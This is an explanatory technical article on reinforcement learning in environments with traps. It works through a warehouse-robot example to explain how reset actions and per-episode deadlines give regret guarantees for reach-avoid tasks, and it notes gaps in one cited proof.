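# Episode Deadlines and Reset Actions as Limits on the Cost of Learning in Unsafe Environments

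## Learning by trial when some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Trial and error works well where mistakes do little harm. A warehouse robot learning the way to its charging dock can take a wrong turn, notice, and try another. But if the floor has a pit, the robot may drive into it on its third try and get stuck, and then it learns nothing more about the route, however long the experiment runs.

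Two mechanisms limit the time lost. A reset action is a transition, added to the environment's own dynamics, that puts the robot back at its starting point once it has entered the pit. A deadline ends each run after a set number of steps, so that a robot driving in circles, or stuck somewhere nobody thought to mark, loses a known amount of time at most. Neither mechanism prevents the fall. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine the two and prove that the learner's total shortfall against the best possible behaviour grows roughly like the square root of the number of runs. (Temporal logic is a formal language for tasks such as "reach the dock and never enter the pit".)

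### A warehouse with four states

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a fixed probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. The learner knows the states and actions but has to estimate the probabilities from experience.

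Suppose the robot begins at Start and has to reach Dock. The other two states are Pit and Closet, a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot. At Start the robot has two actions. *Ledge* brings it to Dock with probability 0.7, drops it into Pit with probability 0.1, and leaves it at Start with probability 0.2 because its wheels slip. *Corridor* brings it to Dock with probability 0.3, takes it into Closet with probability 0.1, and leaves it at Start with probability 0.6 because of traffic. No action leads out of Pit or Closet.

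A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Only Start offers a real choice, so there are two policies. If p is the probability that the ledge policy ever reaches Dock, then p = 0.7 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.875. For the corridor policy, p = 0.3 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.75. A policy's hitting time is the random number of steps it takes to reach Dock. Under the ledge policy, one run in eight never reaches Dock, so the hitting time is sometimes infinite and its average is therefore infinite.

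In a reach-avoid task, the learner must reach a goal state without first entering an unsafe state. Here, the goal state is Dock and the unsafe state is Pit. An episode starts at the initial state and ends when the robot reaches the goal or the deadline passes. If the robot falls into Pit and triggers a reset, it tries again within the same episode, so one episode can contain several attempts.

An unsafe state is one that a designer has listed as forbidden for the task. A trap is a state or region from which the learner can no longer reach the goal, which depends on the dynamics and not on the list. Pit is both, while Closet is a trap that does the robot no harm. A painted walkway for pedestrians would be unsafe without being a trap, since the robot could drive straight off it. Harmless traps are common in practice. For example, *When to Ask for Help* describes a robot arm that pushes an object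 off the table, so that a person has to put it back before learning can continue.

This difference does not affect the success probability. A robot that has touched the walkway has failed the reach-avoid task even if it later parks at Dock, so Majumdar and colleagues model every unsafe state as absorbing, meaning that no action leaves it without a reset. The difference does matter for triggering the reset, because a designer can label unsafe states in advance, but recognising a trap like Closet requires knowledge of the transitions, which the learner lacks at first.

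### Regret, and why its growth rate matters

Let v* be the highest success probability that any policy achieves from the initial state, and v_k the success probability of the policy the learner uses in episode k. The regret after K episodes, measured in success probability, is

R(K) = (v* − v_1) + (v* − v_2) + … + (v* − v_K).

In the warehouse, v* is 0.875, and each episode on the corridor policy adds 0.125 to the regret. A learner that never switched to the ledge would have a regret of 0.125K, which is linear in K.

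Each episode adds at most 1 to the regret, so every learner, even one that never learns, satisfies R(K) ≤ K. An upper bound is useful when it is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than K, because the average shortfall per episode, R(K)/K, then tends to zero. If the bound has the form c√K, the average is at most c/√K, and running four times as many episodes halves this limit. Learning can therefore stop after about c²/ε² episodes, where ε is the average shortfall we are willing to tolerate. With c = 10 and ε = 0.1, that means 10,000 episodes, and for the first 100 the bound is no better than the trivial one. Many earlier methods for temporal-logic tasks guaranteed only that the policy converges in the limit, which doesn't tell us how many episodes are enough.

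To achieve sublinear regret, a learner has to try actions it knows little about, but not keep trying the bad ones. A common approach is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner counts where each action has led from each state and considers every MDP whose probabilities are close enough to the observed frequencies, with a margin that shrinks as the counts grow. It picks the most favourable of these MDPs, called the optimistic model, and follows the best policy for it. If the policy does as well as the model predicts, the learner has lost nothing. If it does worse, the learner uses the new data to rule out that model and picks another. Suppose the robot has tried *corridor* fifty times and *ledge* twice, with one fall. After only two trials, an MDP in which *ledge* nearly always works is still plausible, so an optimistic robot tries it again, which is the right choice in this warehouse.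 By the same reasoning, it will try every other ledge in the building, including those that no robot can cross.

### Heaven or Hell

Without resets, one such trial can determine all later reward. The standard demonstration uses two worlds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) credits it to a 2005 book by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In World 1, action α leads to hell, where every later step gives a reward of 0, and action β leads to heaven, where every later step gives a reward of 1. World 2 is the same with the actions swapped. The learner can never leave either place. Regret here is the reward the best policy collects in m steps minus the reward the learner collects.

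| First action | Regret in World 1 | Regret in World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α | m | 0 |
| β | 0 | m |

The learner picks its first action before it has seen anything, so it must choose α with the same probability q in both worlds. Its expected regret is then qm in World 1 and (1 − q)m in World 2. These sum to m, so the expected regret is at least m/2 in at least one world, however large m is. Better learning after the first step cannot reduce this regret, because no later choice makes any difference.

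Avoiding both actions does not help either. If we add a third action that gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the learner where it is, a learner that always takes this action has a regret of m/2 in both worlds. Plaut and colleagues describe this same bind. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

The argument is about guarantees that hold in both worlds at once. A learner with good reason to believe it is in World 2 can take α and will usually do well. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that a learner that faces traps and has no resets needs some prior knowledge, either built in or supplied by a person.

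For the robot, heaven and hell could be two unmarked doors, one leading to Dock and the other to Pit. If the robot has a reset action and each door always leads to the same place, it loses one attempt by choosing the wrong door. It then returns to Start and takes the other door.

### The guarantee for communicating MDPs

Much of the theory of regret excludes Heaven or Hell by assumption. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) states the assumption that it is always possible to recover after one wrong action. Formally, the MDP is communicating, which means that for any two states some policy gets from the first to the second in a finite expected number of steps. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair.

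Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter together with UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm. They proved that in a communicating MDP with S states and A actions, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret in reward after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

D appears in the formula because one exploratory step may take the learner into a bad part of the MDP, and getting back can take up to D steps. Later work still uses D; for instance, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) bounds its regret constant by a term that grows with D³. But in the warehouse, no policy can get from Pit to Start, so the diameter D is infinite and so is the bound.

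Communicating MDPs can also pose a two-world dilemma, but a much milder one. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) constructs two communicating MDPs such that any algorithm with expected regret below T/4 in the first has expected regret of at least c·B·S·A in the second, where c is a constant and B is a parameter of the construction. This lower bound does not grow with T, whereas the one in Heaven or Hell grows with every step.

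Majumdar and colleagues point out that removing the pit would not by itself restore the guarantee for temporal-logic tasks. In such a task, the learner must track what has already happened as well as where it is, so each state of the combined MDP pairs a place with a stage of the task. A robot that has touched the pedestrian walkway can drive back to any other place in the building, but it cannot return to the stage at which it had not yet touched the walkway. The combined MDP is therefore non-communicating in general, even when the building alone is communicating.

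*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents an optimistic algorithm, TUCRL, but it deals with states the learner can never enter, not mistakes it cannot undo. In the video game Breakout, for example, a designer may well include a brick wall with a hole in the middle among the states because it looks plausible, although play that starts from a dense wall never produces it. UCRL2 assigns such unvisited states the highest possible reward and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret is linear. TUCRL ignores a transition to an unvisited state once it has tried the action often enough without seeing that transition, which brings the regret back to about √T. However, Fruit and colleagues assume that the learner can return to its initial state from every state it can reach, and a single pit violates this assumption.

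### Ways around the impossibility

Plaut and colleagues classify approaches to this problem by what each assumes. The most common assumption is recoverability, of which the communicating MDP is one form. Leike defines recoverability more generally. Suppose the worst possible policy runs for t − 1 steps and the best policy then takes over. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the value still obtainable after the switch approaches what it would have been had the best policy run from the start. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) also relaxes the usual requirement, requiring only that the learner can get from every state to the region where the optimal policy settles.

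The assumption that a learner can recover from any mistake suits board games better than machines. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and that a careful skier stays out of a valley with no lift. They argue that most physical systems would break before the learner had explored to any reasonable extent.

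A reset makes recovery possible by changing the environment's dynamics. Plaut and colleagues count it as a form of recoverability because later performance can then make up for an error, as it can in other recoverable environments. They also list learners that start out knowing which actions are dangerous and learners that can ask a mentor.

Another approach keeps the world the same but changes how the learner's shortfall is measured. At each step, it compares the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state. If the learner in World 1 takes α, it gives up an average reward of 1 per step for an average of 0, so its shortfall at that step is 1. It is then in hell, where the best policy also earns 0, so every later shortfall is 0. The total is 1 for every m, whereas the ordinary count gives m. This measure barely penalizes entering the trap because every later comparison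 starts from inside it. Leike makes the same point about asymptotic optimality, which requires a learner to eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. In a trap, all actions are equally bad, and therefore all are optimal.

This way of counting also rewards dangerous behaviour. A learner that must become optimal in every possible environment has to keep testing everything, since any apparent trap might lead to something valuable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that if the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward for ever, then with probability 1 such a learner will either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

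The regret R(K) of Majumdar and colleagues is stricter. In every episode, both v* and v_k are probabilities of success from the initial state, so a policy that often leads into the pit has a low v_k each time the learner uses it, regardless of earlier falls. The comparison assumes that every episode begins at the initial state, but a robot at the bottom of a pit cannot return there by itself.

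## What a reset action changes

A reset returns a robot that has fallen into a pit to its initial state. In the algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues, the learner starts with a list of flagged states and checks its current state against the list at every step. If the state is not on the list, the learner takes the action its policy prescribes and observes the next state. If the state is on the list, the learner ignores the policy and resets to the initial state. Either way, one time step passes.

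Suppose the designer has flagged Pit and Closet, and the robot is following the ledge policy. An episode might go like this:

| Step | State | What happens | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Start | *ledge*, wheels slip | Start |
| 2 | Start | *ledge*, robot falls | Pit |
| 3 | Pit | reset | Start |
| 4 | Start | *ledge*, robot crosses | Dock |

This episode contains two attempts and takes four steps, all of which count towards the deadline. The learner keeps the same policy after the fall because it computes a new one only when the next episode begins, but it does keep the data. It has now seen *ledge* slip once, fail once and succeed once, and the next optimistic model must be consistent with all three results.

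Majumdar and colleagues call this an "artificial reset action" because the designer adds it. "Action" is a loose term, since the learner doesn't choose the reset.

In a simulator, a reset overwrites the current state with the initial one. In a real warehouse, somebody has to winch the robot out of the pit and wheel it back to Start, or build a machine that does so. The algorithm counts either reset as one step, so its step count can badly understate the time and work a physical reset takes.

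Simulators can do more than return to the start. The search method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) restores any state it has visited before, so it can keep returning to the edge of the explored region. It needs this access to the simulator during training but not afterwards. A generative model is more powerful still because it can sample the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Majumdar and colleagues avoid using one because many real systems cannot start from an arbitrary state. With a reset to a single starting point, a learner that wants to test an action ten steps away has to travel those ten steps first. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* counts these steps against its planner's budget each time the planner examines a new point, so the planner cannot search as deeply on the same budget.

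### The expected time to the goal

Suppose an attempt takes 5 steps and reaches the goal with probability 0.8; otherwise it ends in a trap. Without resets, the expected time to the goal is infinite, as it was for the ledge policy.

Now add a reset that takes one step, and let E be the expected time. Every attempt takes 5 steps, and with probability 0.2 the learner then spends one step on a reset and starts again:

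E = 5 + 0.2 · (1 + E), which gives E = 6.5.

Counting attempts gives the same answer. The learner needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, and therefore 0.25 resets, so the total is 1.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.5 steps.

Long delays also become rare. The learner fails three times in a row with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so in more than 99% of runs it reaches the goal within 17 steps, enough for three attempts and two resets. Without resets, only 80% of runs ever reach the goal.

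This works only if the reset is triggered in every trap the policy can enter. If the designer flags Pit but forgets Closet, the ledge policy reaches Dock in 11/7 ≈ 1.6 steps on average, but the corridor policy's expected time is still infinite. If Closet is flagged too, the corridor policy takes 11/3 ≈ 3.7 steps on average. Majumdar and colleagues therefore require the flagged set to contain every state from which the goal is unreachable. From any other state, their learner's policy has some chance of reaching the goal, and it can try again after each failure, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

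### Planning without resets, timing with them

Including the reset in the model the learner plans with would make the success probability useless for choosing a policy, even though the reset does happen during learning. With resets, the ledge policy's probability of ever reaching Dock satisfies p = 0.7 + 0.2p + 0.1p, so p = 1. For the corridor policy, p = 0.3 + 0.6p + 0.1p, and again p = 1. A policy that falls into the pit 99 times out of 100 would also score 1. Only a policy with no chance of reaching the goal would score lower. Regret measured this way would be zero for nearly any learner, including one that never learned anything.

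Expected time does distinguish between these policies, but it favours speed over reliability. A shortcut might take one step and reach the goal with probability 0.5, otherwise ending in a trap. With a one-step reset, its expected time satisfies E = 1 + 0.5 · (1 + E), so E = 3. A learner that minimised expected time would choose the shortcut over the 5-step route above, whose expected time is 6.5 steps, even though the shortcut fails in half of its attempts instead of a fifth. The order would reverse only if a reset took about six steps or more.

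Adding resets and running UCRL2 would not solve the problem. If the robot could reset from every state, including Dock, the diameter of the warehouse would fall from infinity to 18 steps, and the regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues would apply. But a learner rewarded with 1 for each arrival at Dock would maximise arrivals per step, and could still prefer a fast route with many falls.

Majumdar and colleagues instead use two versions of the optimistic model. In the planning version, goal states and flagged states are both final. Goal states start with a value of 1 and all other states with 0. The computation then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the highest expected value of the next state that any action and any plausible transition probabilities allow. Flagged states stay at 0 because no action leads out of them. If the learner knew the true probabilities, this would give 0.875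 for *ledge* and 0.75 for *corridor*, and the learner would choose correctly.

Once the learner has its policy, it builds the second version, in which every flagged state leads to the initial state with probability 1. It uses this version only to set the deadline, based on how long the policy is likely to take. The table shows why the reset is necessary here. It gives the probability that a robot following the ledge policy has not yet reached Dock, assuming the model's probabilities are correct.

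| Steps taken | Pit is final | Pit leads to Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.132 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.126 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.0002 |

If Pit is final, the probability that an episode runs into the deadline never falls below 0.125, however late the deadline is. If Pit leads back to Start, a fairly short deadline is enough to make this rare.

The robot can reset while it carries out the policy, but resets do not improve its score because the regret uses v_k, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Majumdar and colleagues score each attempt in their proof as 1 if it ends at the goal and 0 if it ends in a flagged state. An episode that reaches Dock after two falls therefore counts as one success in three attempts.

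### How much a reset can save

*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (Moulin and Neu, 2023) explains why resets are sometimes unavoidable. A state is transient if the learner eventually leaves it and never returns. In the warehouse, Start is transient because every policy ends up in Dock, Pit or Closet. If all the states around the start are transient, a learner in one unbroken run passes through these important states only once, which is not enough to learn a good policy for them. Moulin and Neu list their algorithm's need for resets as a limitation, but they believe it is inherent to the problem.

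A reset can also save a great deal of time even when the learner could get back without one. *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs* (Lim and Auer, 2012) shows this for exploration without rewards. The learner starts at a fixed state in an unknown MDP and has a reset action that returns it there. It must learn to reach every state within a certain range, and it is judged by how much exploration it needs. The environment may be very large, so without the reset the learner could wander off and spend most of its time far from the states it must learn to reach.

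Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, ask whether this assumption is needed. Their learner must find the goals it can reach from the initial state within L steps on average and, for each one, return a policy whose expected time to reach it is within ε steps of the shortest possible. The learner can take the reset action in any state, and it always leads to the initial state.

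Their Lemma 5 shows that with the reset action, a learner can finish in a number of steps polynomial in L, 1/ε, the number of states S and the number of actions A. Their algorithm needs about L³SA/ε² steps when ε is small, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The lemma also shows that without the reset, in some MDPs every algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to the diameter D, which can be exponentially larger than L, S, A and 1/ε.

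The proof uses an MDP with five states and at least four actions. One action, called the key here, is special, and the learner does not know which one it is.

| State | Action | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | any | Fork with probability η, otherwise Queue |
| Queue | any | Goal with probability ζ, otherwise Queue |
| Fork | the key | Goal |
| Fork | any other | Swamp |
| Swamp | any | Goal with probability η/2, otherwise Swamp |
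| Goal | any | Start |

Let ζ be 0.1 and η be one in a million. Nearly every trip goes through Queue, and the best policy takes about 11 steps. A policy that picks the wrong action at Fork enters Swamp and stays there for an average of 2/η steps, or two million. This happens on one trip in a million, but it adds η · 2/η = 2 steps to the expected time. That exceeds the permitted error ε, which is at most 1, so the learner has to know the key.

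The learner can find the key only by visiting Fork, and no action makes a visit more likely. With probability at least one half, the first visit takes at least 1/(9η) steps, which is about 111,000. Until then, the learner has to guess among four or more actions. We can make the wait arbitrarily long by shrinking η, without changing L, S, A or ε.

A reset makes finding Fork unnecessary, though it does not help the learner find it any sooner. If V is the best expected time from Start, a policy that resets whenever it arrives at Fork has an expected time of V/(1 − η), because it only has to repeat the rare trips that go wrong. With the numbers above, it takes about 0.00001 more steps on average than the best policy.

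Tarbouriech and colleagues also ran their algorithm on a grid with 52 states, four of them in a second room that the learner could enter from the start only with probability 0.001. Over 1,000 episodes, the algorithm learned to disregard the second room and chose its goals mainly from the first-room states farthest from the start.

Lemma 5 is weaker evidence for resets in reach-avoid tasks than the word "exponential" suggests. The five-state MDP contains no trap, since the learner always leaves Swamp eventually. The difficulty comes entirely from measuring expected time. If we measured success probability instead, a wrong guess at Fork would not lower it. Even if Swamp were a true trap, the guess would lower the success probability by at most η, or one in a million. So the lemma supports using resets to control how long an episode takes, as Majumdar and colleagues' second model does. Heaven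 or Hell and the transient start are the better arguments for using resets to improve success probability.

Researchers still rely on the lemma. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) propose an exploration method that picks rarely visited goals within the learner's reach. In a theoretical appendix, they assume that the learner returns to its initial state after every episode, and they cite Lemma 5 to argue that this assumption is more than a convenience. The appendix studies a simplified variant of the method and proves no learning guarantee for SUN itself.

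### Resets on request, on a schedule and at random

The reset in Yang and colleagues' appendix differs from the one in Lemma 5. Tarbouriech and colleagues let the learner reset at any time, whereas in fixed-length episodes the environment returns the learner to the start after H steps, wherever it is. With the fixed length, nobody has to recognise a trap, but a learner that falls into one loses the rest of the episode. In the example with 5-step attempts, the expected time to the goal is 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 10 steps with 20-step episodes and 30 steps with 100-step episodes.

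Some of the time between a fall and a scheduled reset may still be useful. One of Yang and colleagues' test grids has a room that the learner can enter by accident but cannot leave. A learner that commits to one goal per episode may spend the rest of the episode trying to reach a place outside the room. SUN abandons a goal once its estimated chance of success falls below the estimate it made when choosing that goal. It can then pick a new goal inside the room and explore there until the episode ends.

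Moulin and Neu use random resets. After every step, their learner returns to the start with probability 1 − γ, where γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A run therefore lasts at least t steps with probability γ^t, which is also the weight that discounting gives a reward t steps away. As a result, the learner visits states in proportion to their weight in the discounted total. With γ = 0.9, a run lasts 10 steps on average, and a learner stuck in a trap also waits an average of 10 steps for a reset. However, about a third of the 5-step attempts are reset before their last step.

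| Reset in the 5-step example | Expected steps to the goal |
| --- | --- |
| None | infinite |
| One step after entering a flagged trap | 6.5 |
| Every 20 steps | 10 |
| With probability 0.1 after each step | about 10 |

The flagged reset is the fastest, but it is the only one of these that requires a list of traps.

Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm could reset at any moment, but it follows a schedule, running each policy for H steps and then resetting. H depends on L and ε, and is 614 for L = 10 and ε = 0.1. The policies it returns also follow this schedule, so whoever uses them must be able to provide resets after training. Majumdar and colleagues judge a policy by a single attempt, which is the right measure for a robot that nobody can rescue once it is in service.

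During training, their learner returns to the start whenever it enters a flagged state or an episode ends. The return at the end of the episode would free the robot even from a closet that nobody had flagged, though the robot might have to wait there for most of the episode. A shorter episode would reduce the wait, but a robot whose only route to the goal took five steps would never reach it in a four-step episode.

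## How long an episode may run

A deadline that is too short can keep the robot from ever reaching the far half of the building. Its estimates for that half then never improve, however many episodes it runs. A short deadline therefore rules out policies that are good but slow, and it also prevents the robot from collecting the data that would show they are good.

A deadline that is too long can waste steps. If the robot follows a policy that sends it round and round between two shelves, a 1,000-step deadline means it repeats the same few transitions for the whole episode.

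The interruption does not directly increase the regret R(K), because v_k is the policy's success probability without a deadline. It does harm later, when the learner has to choose with less data.

The right deadline depends on the policy, so Majumdar and colleagues compute a new one in every episode.

### The probability of not having arrived yet

The computation starts from the second version of the optimistic model, in which every flagged state leads to Start. Let Q be the matrix of one-step probabilities between the non-goal states under the chosen policy. For the ledge policy with the true probabilities, leaving out Closet because its row is the same as Pit's, Q looks like this:

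| From | To Start | To Pit | Row sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dock has no row or column, so the Start row adds up to only 0.3. The missing 0.7 is the probability of reaching Dock from Start in one step.

Multiplying Q by itself gives the probabilities for two steps. The entry from Start to Start is 0.2 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.14, and the entry from Start to Pit is 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02. They add up to 0.16, the probability that the robot has not reached Dock after two steps. In general, if τ(s) is the hitting time from state s, then

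P(τ(s) > n) = the sum of row s of Qⁿ.

This probability is called the tail of the hitting time. The Start row gives the numbers in the earlier table. From Pit, the reset takes one step, so the same numbers appear one step later. A computer can start with a column of ones and repeatedly multiply it by Q instead of computing the full matrix powers. Each multiplication gives all the row sums for one more step.

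### A deadline for each policy

The deadline H_k for episode k is the smallest n greater than 1 for which the largest row sum of Qⁿ is at most 1/√k. Under the learner's model, the policy then has at most a 1/√k probability of failing to reach the goal by the deadline, from any state.

Suppose a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.1 on every step, wherever it is. The probability that it has not reached the goal after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. In episode 100, the threshold is 0.1. Since 0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098, the deadline is 22 steps. By episode 10,000, the threshold has fallen to 0.01, but the deadline has only doubled to 44 steps.

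In the warehouse, with the true probabilities and both traps flagged, the ledge policy may run for 4 steps in episode 100 and 7 in episode 10,000. The corridor policy may run for 9 steps and 16 steps, respectively.

Why 1/√k? If the model were right, the thresholds would add up to a limit on the expected number of missed deadlines. Majumdar and colleagues define the rule with a threshold of k^(−1/q) for any whole number q above 1, and use q = 2 in their proof. For the policy with a 0.1 chance per step, some alternatives compare as follows:

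| Threshold | Deadline at k = 100 | Deadline at k = 10,000 | Sum of thresholds over 10,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 throughout | 22 | 22 | 1,000 |
| k^(−1/3) | 15 | 30 | about 695 |
| k^(−1/2) | 22 | 44 | about 199 |
| 1/k | 44 | 88 | about 10 |

With a constant threshold, such as 1/10, the learner could keep missing one deadline in ten, so the bound on missed deadlines would grow linearly with the number of episodes, K. With a threshold of 1/√k in episode k, the sum of the thresholds stays below 2√K. A threshold of 1/k would make the sum much smaller, but it would require longer deadlines without improving the bound's growth rate, because the bound must already include roughly √K missed deadlines due to errors in the estimated probabilities.

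The model is usually wrong, and at first it is too optimistic about how soon the robot can reach the goal. With four states, two actions and δ = 0.1, where δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, the confidence margin is very wide. The robot has to try *ledge* more than 900 times before the optimistic model includes any chance that it might not reach Dock on the first step. Until then, the ledge policy gets the minimum deadline of two steps. This is less harmful than it sounds, because deadlines lengthen as the robot learns about the area around Start. Once it has learned that the first few steps of a route do not end at the goal, the model can only place the goal further along, so the deadline gives the robot time to go there.

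If the model is too optimistic, the deadline also interrupts policies that need more time. When the model estimates a success probability of 0.1 per step and the true value is 0.02, the deadline in episode 100 is 22 steps, and the robot misses it 64% of the time. But each miss adds data, and once the estimate has fallen to 0.02, the same threshold gives a deadline of 114 steps.

### The pivot horizon

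The rule comes from UC-SSP, an algorithm that Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues introduced in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2020). UC-SSP is designed for the stochastic shortest path problem, in which the learner has to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. Each action costs between c_min and c_max, which are known and positive. The basic version has no traps, so from every state some policy reaches the goal with certainty.

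An episode of UC-SSP ends only at the goal. Without a limit, a policy that never reached the goal would accumulate infinite cost. The learner therefore abandons its policy after a number of steps that Tarbouriech and colleagues call the "pivot horizon" and tries to finish the episode another way.

An episode has up to two phases. In the first, the learner follows the policy with the lowest expected cost in its optimistic model. If it has not reached the goal by the pivot horizon, it enters the second phase, where it ignores costs and follows the policy that is fastest in the model, with a new horizon. If it has still not reached the goal by then, it updates the model, computes another fastest policy from its current state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

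If the pivot horizon is too short, the learner often enters the second phase, where it may take a high-cost route because it is quick. If the horizon is too long, the learner keeps incurring costs under a first-phase policy that never reaches the goal. Ideally the horizon would be slightly longer than the time the best policy needs. The learner does not know that time, so UC-SSP uses the time predicted by the optimistic model. The threshold is 1/√k in the first phase and 1/√G in the second, where G counts the second-phase policies run so far, including the current one. UC-SSP applies the threshold to Qⁿ⁻¹ instead of Qⁿ, so its horizons are one step longer, which makes them 23 and 45 steps in the example above.

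UC-SSP uses the largest row sum because a second-phase policy can start in any state. Majumdar and colleagues kept the largest row sum but dropped the second phase, so their learner always begins at Start. The sum of the Start row alone would give the model's probability that an episode misses its deadline, and using it in the warehouse would save one step.

The choice of row matters more when the designer has forgotten a trap. If Closet is missing from the flagged list, its row determines the deadline, even for the ledge policy, which never goes there. With the true probabilities, that row sum would stay at 1 for every n, and the rule would give no deadline. The optimistic model always leaves some chance of escape, so the deadline is finite. But the more evidence the robot collects that nothing leaves Closet, the longer the deadline becomes.

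### How fast deadlines can grow

The learner can compute its deadline without knowing how hard the environment is. The regret proofs also require deadlines to grow slowly with k. Their bounds grow with the square root of the longest deadline, so they would be useless if deadlines grew in proportion to k.

For UC-SSP, let Ω_K be the longest first-phase horizon in K episodes. Let D be the SSP-diameter: take the shortest possible expected time to the goal from each state, and D is the largest of these times. Unlike the diameter that Jaksch and colleagues use, it covers only trips to the goal. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, as long as the true MDP lies within the confidence margins,

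Ω_K ≤ 6 · (c_max/c_min) · D · log(2√K), rounded up to a whole number.

The logarithm is natural. The proof first bounds the average hitting time in the optimistic model, then uses that to bound long delays.

The best policy costs at most c_max · D on average, because it does at least as well as the fastest policy, which takes at most D steps on average at no more than c_max each. The optimistic model promises a cost no higher than that. Every step costs at least c_min, so a policy with a low expected cost cannot take very long. With an allowance for stopping the computation of the policy slightly early, its expected hitting time in the model is at most

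λ = 2 · c_max · D / c_min.

An average alone gives only a weak bound on the probability of a long delay. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean λ exceeds h with probability at most λ/h. To reduce this bound to 1/√k in episode k, h must be λ√k. For a policy that takes 10 steps on average, h would be 1,000 steps in episode 10,000, whereas the true deadline is about 45 steps.

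The remedy is to apply the inequality to τ^r, the hitting time raised to a power r. Large values of τ then weigh much more, so a limit on the average of τ^r rules out long delays more effectively. Such a limit exists because τ comes from a Markov chain. If the expected time is at most λ from every state, then a learner that has already been travelling for a long time still expects to need at most λ more steps. From this property, Tarbouriech and colleagues derive

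E[τ^r] ≤ 2(rλ)^r

for every whole number r ≥ 1, provided that λ is at least 2. Markov's inequality then gives

P(τ ≥ H − 1) ≤ 2(rλ)^r / (H − 1)^r.

Here H is the pivot horizon, the smallest value that satisfies the rule. One step less would have been too short, so from at least one state the probability on the left is greater than 1/√k. Putting the two together gives

H − 1 < r · λ · (2√k)^(1/r).

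The last step is to choose an r large enough to avoid a high power of k but small enough to limit the first factor. With r equal to log(2√k), rounded up, the last factor is at most e ≈ 2.72, and only the logarithm in r grows with k. Multiplying by the 2 in λ gives about 5.4, and the final bound uses 6 instead. In the example with an average of 10 steps and k = 10,000, r is 6 and the limit is about 145 steps, which is still three times the true horizon but far below 1,000.

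The bound includes the ratio c_max/c_min because the policy with the lowest total cost may be slow. If c_min is a hundredth of c_max, that policy can take up to a hundred times as long as the fastest one. If some actions have zero cost, c_min is 0 and the bound is infinite. For that case, Tarbouriech and colleagues add a small artificial cost to every step and shrink it as k grows. The resulting regret bound grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K.

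A reach-avoid task is exactly this difficult case, since only success counts and time costs nothing. Majumdar and colleagues therefore use a different assumption. They take p_min, a known lower bound on every non-zero transition probability, and argue as follows. From every state outside the flagged set, some path of at most S steps leads to the goal, where S is the number of states. Each step along it has probability at least p_min, so the learner completes the path with probability at least p_min^S. It fails l times in a row with probability at most (1 − p_min^S)^l, which is at most δ/6 once l reaches log(δ/6)/log(1 − p_min^S). As each try takes at most S steps, the total is

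Λ = S · log(δ/6) / log(1 − p_min^S).

The same moment argument then applies, with Λ in place of λ. Their Lemma 4.4 states that with probability at least 1 − δ/6, the longest deadline in K episodes is at most 3Λ · log(2√K), rounded up. This bound grows as slowly with K as the one for UC-SSP, but Λ is exponential in the number of states.

The proof has two gaps. The smaller one is that Λ limits the length of a single run with high confidence, while the moment argument requires a limit on the average length. This is easy to fix because the same reasoning about paths limits the average to S/p_min^S, which is below Λ for any p_min up to one half.

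The larger gap is in Majumdar and colleagues' claim that the learner reaches the goal at least as quickly in the optimistic model as in the real MDP. They infer this from the model's optimism, but the model is optimistic about whether the policy succeeds, not about how soon. The model's transition probabilities also aren't limited by p_min, which applies only to the real ones.

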